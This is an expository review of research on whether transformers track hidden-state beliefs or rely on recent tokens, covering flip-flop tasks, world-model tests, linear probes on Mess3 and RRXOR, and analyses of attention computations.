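Flip-flop language modeling lets experimenters control how far back the useful evidence lies. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a minimal test of memory. A sequence alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction "w" writes the following bit to memory, "i" means ignore the following bit, and "r" must be followed by the bit most recently written. After "w 0 i 1 i 0 r", the next token is 0.

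Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 512 tokens in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and 10% each were "write" and "read". They tested the models on sparse sequences with 98% "ignore" instructions and dense sequences with 10%. The transformers could appear error-free on new sequences like the training ones, but they made scattered errors on both sparse and dense sequences. Error rates varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it trained on one twentieth as many sequences.

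A short window does not explain these results. On sparse sequences, a rule that reads only the last 20 tokens would be right only about 60% of the time, because it usually sees neither a "write" nor a "read" and has to guess the bit. The transformers answered most reads in these sequences correctly, so they were using much older tokens. They also made errors on dense sequences, where the correct bit is usually close by. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention can be spread too thinly over many positions or concentrate on the wrong one.

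They trained 10,625 transformers in all to see whether other settings would remove the errors. Rewarding the networks for concentrating their attention on fewer positions cut the errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. Training on rare sequences worked best. When the training data included both very sparse and very dense sequences, 6 of 25 runs made no detected errors.

Later work solved the task more reliably by changing how attention handles position. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), transformers with ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens, solved both sparse and dense versions almost perfectly. Models with the widely used RoPE scheme generalised poorly at eight times the training length. Penalising distance may help because the context contains many writes and only the latest is correct.

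*PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer using the paper's own position encoding can solve the task with an error rate below $1/n^{100}$ on sequences of up to n tokens. In the first layer, each bit attends to the instruction before it. In the second, each "r" attends to the latest bit that followed a "w" and copies it. The network therefore searches earlier tokens for the memory bit only when it reaches an "r", instead of keeping the bit up to date at every step.

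An LSTM, by contrast, has to carry the bit in its internal state. Both networks would pass any matched-suffix test on flip-flop sequences. Passing therefore shows that a prediction depends on a distant token, but not whether the model carried a belief forward or looked the token up.

### Testing whether histories lead to the same state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed related tests for sources with strict rules, such as board games and routes through a city, in which each token leads from one definite state to another. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, two histories that lead to the same state should allow exactly the same continuations, and if they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be legal after only one of them.

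These continuations may have to be long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that ends only when the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows and seven columns, a predictor that ignores the board and always gives each column the same probability chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns if neither has a nearly full column.

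The compression test of Vafa and colleagues uses two histories that lead to the same state, as in a matched-belief pair. A model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. In practice, accepting a continuation means giving each of its tokens a probability above 0.01. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. It measures precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

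Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence began with the trip's origin and destination. The routes came from shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, or random walks:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
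| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All the models produced complete, legal routes to the destination in 96 to 99% of cases. A traveller needs the origin and every turn since then to know when to stop, so the models could not have done this with only a short window of recent tokens. Yet even the random-walk model treated half of its pairs of equivalent histories differently. The models used distant tokens but did not reduce them to a consistent location.

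The low scores of the shortest-path models are harder to interpret. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would have low distinction recall, because it would give almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns. With the altered maps, a traveller's earlier turns also carry information about the street lengths used for that trip, so two histories that reach the same place with the same destination could justify different predictions. Random walks largely avoid both problems, so the compression score of 0.50 is the strongest evidence here.

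The failures affected navigation. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's chosen turns with random legal ones, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% when they replaced 10%. For the random-walk model, 74% of routes were still valid when they replaced 75% of the turns.

Teoh and colleagues trained models on the random-walk data again, for six passes instead of one. A standard transformer now scored 0.65 on compression. They also trained a version that learns to predict its own next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token, which encourages it to form a compact belief. It scored 0.71 and completed 95% of routes in which random detours replaced three quarters of the turns, compared with 85% for the standard version. Another method intended to teach beliefs, called JTP, scored only 0.32 on compression but still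 completed 87% of those routes, which shows that a model can navigate well without treating equivalent histories consistently.

### Searching for histories that cause errors

The 0.01 threshold is a weakness of these scores. A probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another counts as a disagreement, although the difference hardly affects prediction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the threshold by searching for legal histories after which a model's top choice is illegal.

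The study tested 24 chess models, each with 86 million parameters. In the strongest attack, the opponent always played the legal move that made some illegal reply most likely. This attack forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every model trained on random games. Yet the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. Average accuracy missed weaknesses that appear only after particular histories, much as average loss misses the long runs of the even process.

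A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, losing to this attack in about 39% of games. But it lost 86% when Balogh and Jelasity started it from unfamiliar positions, reached by 60 random legal moves. They conclude that the model had not learned the general rules and was safer mainly because its play tended to return to familiar positions. Many models also became unreliable beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. The vectors for later positions in the sequence may have been untrained, as in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, which would be a simpler explanation than a poor record of the board.

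Language models can also describe a state directly. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) asks a model for the chess board after a list of moves, then plays random legal moves from the true board and checks whether they are legal on the board the model gave. Longer continuations can reveal errors that do not affect the next move. A wrong board does not prove that the model lost track of the game, since the model may have tracked the game correctly but written the board incorrectly.

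If a model writes down intermediate steps, its recent tokens may contain the current state. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied compression and distinction scores to the sets of neurons that became active after different histories. The scores were close to 1 at every step. But when the latest written step contains the current state, a model needs only that step and the next input to continue, so it could track the state this well using a short window of recent tokens.

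*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined which histories models group together when learning new tasks. The models tended to make similar predictions for histories that led to different game boards but allowed the same legal next moves. In one example, a model predicted the wrong board, but that board had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. A model that groups histories this way can choose legal moves while confusing boards whose legal moves will differ several turns later. Matched-pair tests need to compare longer continuations to detect this, because the next token alone would look correct.

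## Decoding belief states from activations

If a network tracks a belief state, a probe should be able to decode it from the activations. Most studies that test this follow Shai and colleagues, who trained small transformers on sequences from a source called Mess3.

### The Mess3 experiment

Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its matching token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

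A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves every possible belief towards one corner, which maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal with three parts, one for each possible latest token. Each part has three smaller parts, one for each possible token before that, and so on.

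The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues trained it on next-token prediction alone. They ran it on every possible context, recorded the final layer's activations, and fitted a linear regression from those 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

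Three controls tested whether the fractal was an artefact. It emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the contexts worked about as well on the other 80%, so it was not overfitting. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so a linear map cannot produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

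The network had already seen the contexts that were held out from the probe. There are only 59,049 possible strings of ten tokens, so a million training steps with 64 sequences each would have covered them about a thousand times. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network would compute correct beliefs for unfamiliar contexts.

On Mess3, the probability that A comes next is 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. So, as in the two-state source, a probe that seems to decode the belief may be decoding only the prediction that the network was trained to make.

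### Different beliefs with the same prediction

To separate the two, Shai and colleagues used a second source, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR). It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two were equal and 1 if they differed, and then repeats the process. An observer who starts at an unknown point in this cycle can reach 36 different beliefs. As in the source with the random bit, many of these beliefs give the same next-token prediction but different predictions for later tokens.

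No single layer of the trained network gave a good fit to these beliefs, but a regression on all the layers joined together did. Distances between the points it recovered matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95. Distances between next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31.

Shai and colleagues suggest that the final layer can drop distinctions that no longer matter for the next token, while earlier layers keep them for later positions to use. But with the layers joined, the regression has at least 256 inputs per context, and there are at most 2,046 binary strings of up to ten tokens. The held-out and shuffled controls they describe were for Mess3, so overfitting is a greater concern here.

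A model can predict perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that does this on RRXOR. The linear layout in the trained network is therefore a finding about what training produces.

The RRXOR result is evidence that the network represents more than its next-token prediction, but it is not evidence against the hypothesis that the network stores recent tokens, because two contexts with different beliefs always contain different tokens.

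### How much of the belief comes from recent tokens

The correct belief is a function of the tokens, so anything that preserves the tokens preserves the belief. For Mess3, we can calculate how many tokens a probe needs and how the network must combine them. The table gives the share of the variance in the correct belief that two methods can recover from the last k tokens, weighting contexts by how often they occur. The methods are the best linear map from the raw tokens and a truncated filter that starts with equal belief in every state.

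| Tokens used | Truncated filter | Linear map from raw tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 96% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The truncated filter also reproduces the fractal. With five tokens, it produces up to 243 points arranged in the fractal's first five levels, and the remaining detail is too fine to see in a plot. Its squared error, averaged over a ten-token window, is about 0.0003, even when summed over the three states. The network's error of 0.0004 is therefore not evidence that it uses more than the last five tokens.

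Even with unlimited context, the linear map misses about 3% of the variance, more than ten times as much as the network's probe missed. A network that only copied recent tokens into its residual stream, without combining them further, could not have produced the close fit that Shai and colleagues found. Their network had learned to combine evidence in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires, though perhaps only over a short window.

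Later experiments support this reading. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that linear maps from randomly initialised networks fitted the Mess3 beliefs poorly. They also compared trained activations with two sets of beliefs, one from the true source and one from an approximation in which only the last three tokens matter. The angles between recovered beliefs matched the angles between the intended ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00 for the true source and 0.5 to 0.88 for the approximation.

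This comparison tests only one way of representing suffix rules. The approximation treats each string of three tokens as its own hidden state. An observer who has read three tokens is certain of that state, so the "beliefs" after different strings are at right angles to each other. The poor match is evidence against the network giving each row of a lookup table its own direction. A truncated filter on three tokens would place similar strings close together, and its points would account for 98.5% of the variance in the true beliefs.

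Riechers, Elliott and Shai found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Because this geometry appears both in networks that carry a state forward and in networks that can look back at old tokens, it can't be used to tell whether a network updated an earlier belief or worked out a new one from the tokens.

### When raw tokens do as well as a trained network

X ran the controls that the objection calls for. The sources had four hidden states and six tokens, and the same transition probabilities at three levels of noise in the tokens. At each level, X trained five two-layer transformers, 15 in all, and fitted linear probes to their last layer. One control gave the probe the last four raw tokens instead of activations. Another used activations from an untrained transformer of the same design. The table shows the average KL divergence of the probe's belief from the correct one, in nats:

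| Noise | Trained network | Last four tokens | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0291 | 0.0272 | 0.0319 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0114 | 0.0247 |
| High | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.0029 |

The raw tokens predicted belief states at least as well as the trained networks' activations at every noise level, and training made almost no difference. The trained networks' R² was 0.93 at low noise, 0.85 at medium and 0.78 at high, which would have looked like good evidence of belief tracking without the controls.

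Two features of the set-up help explain why the result differs from that on Mess3. The hidden state changes at more than a third of the steps, so four tokens contain most of the useful evidence. The networks also had little training. They saw 1,200 sequences at most 30 times each, and training stopped as soon as the loss came within 0.02 nats of the optimum. At high noise, a network could meet this threshold without learning anything from context, because even an observer told the hidden state would beat a predictor using only the overall token frequencies by less than 0.019 nats. The networks' average excess loss at this noise level was 0.019 nats, so they may have learned nothing about the hidden state.

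X's controls therefore show that a probe can recover a belief with an R² above 0.9 from a network that has learned little about it, but not that well-trained transformers lack beliefs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result for a network that designs molecules. Probes recovered drug-likeness almost as well from an untrained copy as from the trained network, with scores of 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so the probes did not detect what training had achieved.

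### Recovering the transitions

X also tested whether the activations fall into groups that behave like the hidden states. A clustering algorithm divided the activations into four groups, and X matched each group to a hidden state using labelled data. X then counted how often the network moved from one group to another on new sequences and compared the resulting table with the true transition probabilities. Lower divergence is better:

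| Noise | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.114 | 0.120 | 1.032 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.964 | 0.355 |
| High | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.367 |

Training helped all five networks at medium noise. At low noise the latest token is nearly enough to identify the state, so even networks with random weights separate the states. At high noise the groups were no better than shuffled ones.

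The four raw tokens were the best source for recovering beliefs but the worst for clustering. The clustering algorithm uses only the distances between vectors, while a linear probe can use a small part of each vector and ignore the rest. Training at medium noise had apparently made differences between states a larger part of the activations, without making the belief any easier to decode. X found related effects when swapping activations between contexts. But a network that learned to run a truncated filter would probably show the same change, so the improvement is weak evidence about the length of the memory.

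### A map that copying could draw

The same problem arises in a dispute about pre-trained models. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a language model random walks on a graph. In the main example, 16 unrelated words such as "apple" and "milk" occupy a four-by-four grid, and each word in the prompt is a neighbour of the one before. As the prompt grew, the model began to predict valid neighbours. Its average activations for the 16 words also came to form a grid when projected onto the two directions in which they varied most (principal component analysis, or PCA). Park, Lee and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and that this allows it to do the task.

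*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid in Llama 3.1 8B and offered a simpler explanation. An induction head that copies the word after an earlier "apple" always gives a valid neighbour, so the model can do the task without a map. After roughly 1,000 tokens, the model gave valid neighbours a total probability of about 0.90. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 0.40, compared with about 0.85 when 32 random heads were disabled.

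When Arditi disabled the induction heads, the model lost most of its accuracy but the grid remained. Disabling the heads that copy the previous token into the current position broke up the grid. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging the activations over many occurrences of "apple" gives a mixture of "apple" and its neighbours. To test whether this mixing is enough to produce the grid, Arditi assigned a random vector to each of the 16 grid positions and added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed a clear grid.

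Arditi acknowledges that this explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, replied with prompts that alternate between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When the same 16 words appeared in both graphs in equal shares, PCA showed the grid in one set of directions and the ring in another. They argue that copying local transitions would have blended the two graphs into one, but this isn't clear, because adding neighbours from both graphs to random vectors would put both patterns into the same vectors, and PCA tends to separate unrelated patterns. PCA always finds directions at right angles to each other, so the right angles here are not extra evidence. On the ring, their measure of how close neighbours are got slightly worse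 with more context, rising from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better).

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced the activation at the last position of a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this switched the model's preference almost completely to the grid. The model even favoured grid neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring prompt, which they take as evidence that it was not merely replaying transitions it had seen. But the transplanted activation came from a 1,400-token grid prompt, which would have contained most of those transitions. An induction head could have retrieved the neighbours and written them into the activation by the 30th of 32 layers, where this effect was strong.

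Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations on new ring prompts moved its predictions 45% of the way to the grid's, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The model seems to represent, at least partly, which graph it is reading. The shift was much weaker for neighbours absent from the ring prompt, so Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the graph operate together. The evidence for copying is stronger, because disabling particular heads removes most of the ability.

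### A hidden variable in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, found the same effect while testing beliefs on text closer to natural language. A language model with 2 billion parameters wrote about 100 million tokens of text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea knew this model's token probabilities under all eight directions and could therefore compute the correct belief exactly.

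A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on the text, learned to track this state to some extent. A linear probe recovered the belief with an R² of 0.49, and the most likely state under the recovered belief was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the optimal observer. A second network was trained on text with the same eight directions, but in which the state could jump to any of the other seven instead of only to a neighbour. Its R² on the ring text was 0.41, so most of the first network's score did not depend on knowing the ring. The two networks scored the same before the first change of state in a document, when knowing the ring does not help. This supports Jerpelea's view that the extra 0.08 comes from having learned how the state moves.

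Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, and identifying one of eight equally likely states takes 2.1 nats. A few recent tokens would therefore give a poor estimate of the state. This makes the text promising for comparing long and short memories, but Jerpelea does not report how well a probe estimates the state from recent tokens alone.

The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the right order. Jerpelea suspected that this was because activations just after a change of state still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so each average is pulled towards its neighbours. Using only tokens from before the first change removes these traces, and the ring then disappeared from the two main directions. A weaker ring remained elsewhere in the activations, accounting for 38% of the variance among the averages, and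 the true order of the states fitted better than any of the 2,519 others. The true order had no such advantage in the two control networks. A similar test on the graph walks would be harder, because every word there follows a neighbour.

### From decodable to dominant

A probe can decode the belief from the activations even when the belief accounts for only a small part of their variation. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) also tests the reverse, predicting the activations from the belief. If the belief explains most of the variation in the activations, little of it is left to encode anything else.

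The sources were random walks on a square grid that had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps, and the transformers received up to eight moves as input. To predict the rest of a walk, an observer needs only the current position and the number of steps taken, so these serve as the belief state. Just after the first attention layer, three numbers explained 86 to 99% of the variance in the activations. Two were the horizontal and vertical displacements, each divided by the number of steps, and the third was the logarithm of the number of steps.

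The network computed them by giving roughly equal attention to every earlier move. Each move contributed a vector for its direction, and opposite moves contributed opposite vectors. The average of these vectors is the displacement per step. Averaging discards the order of the moves, which a store of recent tokens would keep.

In one version, obstacles made the best next-move prediction the same at three positions, although the walks were likely to continue differently later. The activations still separated the three positions, much as the RRXOR network separated beliefs with the same next-token prediction. Later layers turned the position into a prediction for the next move. Recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss, and a probe could recover the position from them too, but the position explained much less of their activations. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the clean layout,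 which comes from the transformer's design.

Here the network does use the whole context to form a compact state. But the task is much easier than tracking a hidden state, because the position is a sum of moves. One average is therefore enough, as it was for coin tosses and Markov chains but not for HMMs. The contexts were also so short that a window of eight moves covers them completely.

On Mess3, the reverse test could rule out a raw store of tokens, because the beliefs vary in only two dimensions, while four recent tokens stored independently would vary in eight. The test could not rule out a truncated filter, whose output varies in the same two dimensions as the correct belief.

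### Scoring only what recent tokens leave out

A better probe test would remove everything that the last k tokens can explain before scoring the rest. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a general method for measuring what activations add to a baseline. It fits one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and activations together, and the difference between their losses measures the new information. But if the baseline is a list of recent tokens and the probe is linear, this method can count a useful combination of those tokens as new information. On Mess3, a network that ran a truncated filter on the last four tokens would raise the explained variance from 96.5% to 99.5% without using any older tokens.

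An HMM allows an exact correction. Let $b_t$ be the correct belief, and subtract its average over all contexts that end in the same k tokens:

$$r_t = b_t - \mathbb{E}[\,b_t \mid \text{last } k \text{ tokens}\,]$$

In a stationary source, the average is what a truncated filter gives if it starts from the long-run frequencies of the states. The experimenter fits a probe to predict the remainder $r_t$ from the activations and scores its prediction $\hat r_t$ on new contexts:

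$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_t - \hat r_t\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_t\rVert^2}$$

The remainder averages to zero for every k-token ending, so no function of the last k tokens, however complicated, can score above zero except through chance variation in the sample. A positive score means that the activations contain evidence from earlier tokens.

Matched-suffix pairs make the test easy to interpret because the part of the belief that comes from the shared ending cancels when the two contexts are compared. In the two-state source, the correct belief in A is 0.56 after "aab" and 0.05 after "bbb". A filter that used only the last token would give 0.20 after either. Subtracting 0.20 leaves remainders of 0.36 and −0.15, so the probe's readings should differ by 0.51. If the activations depended only on the last token, the readings would be identical. Both contexts in a pair should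 have the same length so that the probe can't use the network's position coding to tell them apart.

The test still needs an untrained baseline. Attention with random weights mixes traces of old tokens into every position, and a linear probe may turn these traces into a rough estimate of the remainder. Only the probe's gain in accuracy on a trained network over an untrained one of the same design is evidence of learning. A linear probe on all the raw tokens in the context is a useful second baseline, since it shows how much of the remainder can be estimated without combining the tokens by Bayes' rule.

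The choice of source matters as much as the baselines. With k = 4 on Mess3, the remainder contains only 0.5% of the variance in the belief, so a probe could have an ordinary R² of 0.99 without recovering any of it. A belief-dominated source leaves a much larger remainder to detect. For pre-trained models, the pairs should come from swapping blocks of tokens.

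## What trained attention layers compute

A probe can find a belief in a network's activations without showing how the network computed it. In small transformers, the attention patterns and weights show part of this computation. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so a one-layer network cannot use the belief at token 9 to compute the belief at token 10.

Bayes' rule does not strictly need to work through the tokens in order. Let $M_x$ be the table with entries $T(s,s')E(s',x)$, the probability that the source moves from s to s′ and then emits x. For the two-state source that produced "aab",

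$$M_a = \begin{pmatrix}0.72 & 0.02\\ 0.08 & 0.18\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_b=\begin{pmatrix}0.18 & 0.08\\ 0.02 & 0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the even belief (0.5, 0.5) by $M_a$, $M_a$ and $M_b$ in turn gives (0.0538, 0.0424), and dividing by the total gives the usual belief in A of 0.56. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so a network could multiply the last two matrices first, or many pairs at once. But an attention layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors, so a network must either approximate the product with a sum or build it up over several layers.

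### One correction per token

Piotrowski and colleagues found the approximation by a sum in one-layer transformers. They trained on versions of Mess3 that differ in two numbers. One is x, the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and the other is α, the probability that a state emits its own token. (The Mess3 source of Shai and colleagues has x = 0.05 and α = 0.85.) The networks had a residual stream of 64 numbers, and the researchers ran them on every string of up to ten tokens. The computation has four steps:

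1. Each position supplies a vector whose direction depends only on its token. The three directions point to the corners of a triangle, like the three beliefs that are certain of one state.
2. Attention weights these vectors by distance. The weight of a token n steps back is roughly proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, almost regardless of what the tokens are.
3. The network adds the weighted vectors to the residual stream. Over all contexts, the sums form a fractal that differs visibly from the fractal of correct beliefs.
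4. The MLP bends this fractal into the correct one, working on each position separately.

Piotrowski and colleagues derived the sum by asking what Bayes' rule would become if every token had to make its correction without knowing about the others. They call the result a constrained belief update:

$$\tilde b_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid x_s) - \pi\big]$$

Here π contains the long-run frequencies of the hidden states, $S_d$ is the state at position d, and each bracket is the change in belief from seeing only the token at position s. On Mess3, each bracket is multiplied at every step by 1 − 3x, the second eigenvalue λ₂ of the transition table. A token therefore keeps 20% of its weight after ten steps when x = 0.05, and less than 1% after eight steps when x = 0.15.

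On the two-state source, λ₂ is 0.8 and a single token moves the belief in A up or down by 0.3. For "aab", the sum is 0.5 + 0.19 + 0.24 − 0.30, or 0.63:

| Tokens | Sum of separate corrections | Correct belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| baa | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| aa | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| aaa | 1.23 | 0.95 |

The sum gives repeated evidence too much weight and can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. An MLP can correct most of this error, because a larger sum usually corresponds to a larger belief. But the sum loses some information, so no function of it alone is exact. For example, the strings "aabbba" and "baabab" have sums of 0.44 and 0.43, while the correct beliefs are 0.46 and 0.39.

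The theory implies that one attention head should not be enough when x is above 1/3. In that range, 1 − 3x is negative, so the correction from a token changes sign with every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. The trained networks matched this prediction. Networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted worse. Networks with two heads used one for even distances and the other for odd distances, with vectors pointing in opposite directions.

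The theory predicted the wrong sign for the token embeddings in the first two positions. The sums matched the formula best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. The mismatch grew outside that range, where Shai and colleagues' source lies.

The formula can't explain every source either. In RRXOR, an earlier bit on its own carries no information about the current state, so its correction is zero. Only combinations of bits provide useful evidence, so a network that predicts RRXOR well must combine them in a way the formula doesn't describe.

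### The same design described as a window rule

Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a very similar network, also with one layer, one head and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and described it as a finite-window predictor. The source had three states and three tokens, with slow state changes and noisy emissions, and the training set contained about 4,000 sequences of 2,049 tokens. In a variant with 12 tokens, increasing the number of layers to as many as 24 did not improve prediction.

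The network attended mainly to a few recent tokens. To find out what it did with them, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed the best linear rule for predicting the next token from the last eight. They then fitted a linear probe that reads those eight tokens from the network's 64-number vector after attention. Applying the rule to the probe's output gives a predicted map from this vector to the scores of the three possible next tokens. The predicted map was almost the same as the network's own. When they repeated the comparison with other window lengths, the difference shrank as the window grew and levelled off near six tokens.

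Attention adds up separate contributions from recent tokens, and the MLP supplies the interactions between them. Dai and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are proportional, to compare the network with linear features of recent tokens and with a full table of token strings. After attention, the similarity reached about 0.95 for the linear features but only 0.76 for the table. In the final predictions, the similarity was close to 1 for the table at every window length but fell to 0.97 for the linear rule as the window grew. A table of eight-token strings has 6,561 rows, far more than 64 numbers could separate linearly.

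The two papers thus describe nearly the same computation:

| Stage | As a constrained belief update | As a finite-window rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Adds one belief correction per token | Adds one score contribution per recent token |
| Older tokens | Lose weight as the state changes | Have little weight beyond about six tokens |
| MLP | Turns the sum into the correct belief | Turns the sum into the table's prediction |

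The levelling-off near six tokens is weak evidence that the network's memory has a fixed limit. Once older tokens have almost no weight in the best linear rule, lengthening the window cannot bring the rule much closer to the network, whatever the network does. The network could also match the rule without storing a list of tokens, because the rule uses only their weighted sum. In one of Piotrowski and colleagues' networks (x = 0.15, α = 0.6), three directions accounted for 98.6% of the variance after attention. Storing eight tokens separately would take 16 directions, so this network mostly stored a summary.

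### Evidence that would favour one description

The constrained update and the best linear rule imply different attention patterns. In the constrained update, a token's weight falls by a factor of λ₂ per step, however noisy the tokens are. In the best linear rule it falls faster, because neighbouring tokens carry overlapping evidence and the rule avoids counting it twice. Noisier tokens overlap less, so noise brings the two rates together. For a long window and squared error, the factors per step are:

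| Source | Constrained update | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 with x = 0.15, α = 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-state source | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Mess3 with x = 0.05, α = 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

For the last of these sources, a token five steps back would have 44% of the latest token's weight under the constrained update and 3% under the linear rule, a difference an experimenter could easily measure.

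The existing results somewhat favour the linear rule's weights. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that attention reached further back when they made the tokens noisier, which the constrained update does not predict. If their three-state source has a λ₂ of 0.9, like their four-state sources with equally random transitions, the constrained update would also put less than half of the total weight on the last six tokens. In the networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, the constrained update fitted best for fairly noisy tokens, where the two rates are nearly equal. This reading is tentative because a token's influence depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight.

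One result from Dai and colleagues (2026) fits neither account. They report that attention also reached further back when transitions became more random, and they attribute this to slower forgetting. But elsewhere in the paper, more random transitions go with faster forgetting, which should shorten the useful window. The experiment needs to be repeated before it can count as evidence for either account.

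Even a perfect match with the linear rule's weights would not refute belief tracking, because the correct belief update also avoids double counting. Faster decay is therefore evidence only against the formula with independent corrections. Evidence for belief tracking must show that the network computes something more general than next-token scores. A source like RRXOR allows such a test, but Mess3 does not. The score-map comparison by Dai and colleagues (2026) covers only next-token scores, so it cannot provide this evidence.

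Another kind of evidence is an internal quantity that controls several predictions as a single belief would. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, looked for such a quantity in 45 tiny transformers with about 4,000 parameters each. Their sequences consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token is the "parent", which is plus or minus with equal probability, and the other two are its "children". Each child matches the parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three families the group comes from. If the parent comes last, a network has to infer it from the children.

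With a matching probability of 0.8, one plus child gives odds of 4 to 1 that the parent is plus, and two give 16 to 1. The networks' attention averages the tokens, so two plus children move the average no further towards plus than one does. The network instead counts the children indirectly through layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed size before the output. Averaging two different tokens partly cancels the components that identify them as one child or the other. This shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges the component that favours plus and strengthens the network's belief that the parent is plus.

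In one family per network, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the network to predict the parent from both children. The networks still favoured the right answer, though less confidently than they should have. A table of token strings built from the training data would have no entry for this combination. When the researchers pushed the activations along the plus direction, the predictions for the parent and the remaining child changed together, in close to the ratio Bayes' rule requires. For example, if the belief in a plus parent is 0.8, the remaining child should be plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

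This is good evidence that one internal quantity works as a belief. It doesn't show how long the memory is, since a group has only three tokens. The parent also never changes, so the networks did not have to discount old evidence.

### What more layers make possible

A network with several layers can multiply the tables instead of approximating their product. In the first layer, each position combines its own update with the previous position's. In the second, it combines the result with that of the preceding pair, which extends its span to four tokens. Each further layer doubles the span, so seven layers cover 128 tokens. Computer scientists call this an associative scan.

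Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found signs of such a scan in trained language models. Each input token stands for a rearrangement of three or five objects, and the model has to give the current order after every token. Changing the first of 100 rearrangements changes the final order, so a rule that reads only the later ones can't work. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia models with 160 million parameters on sequences of 100 rearrangements, using the correct order as the training target at every step. This task is more direct than learning hidden states from next-token prediction.

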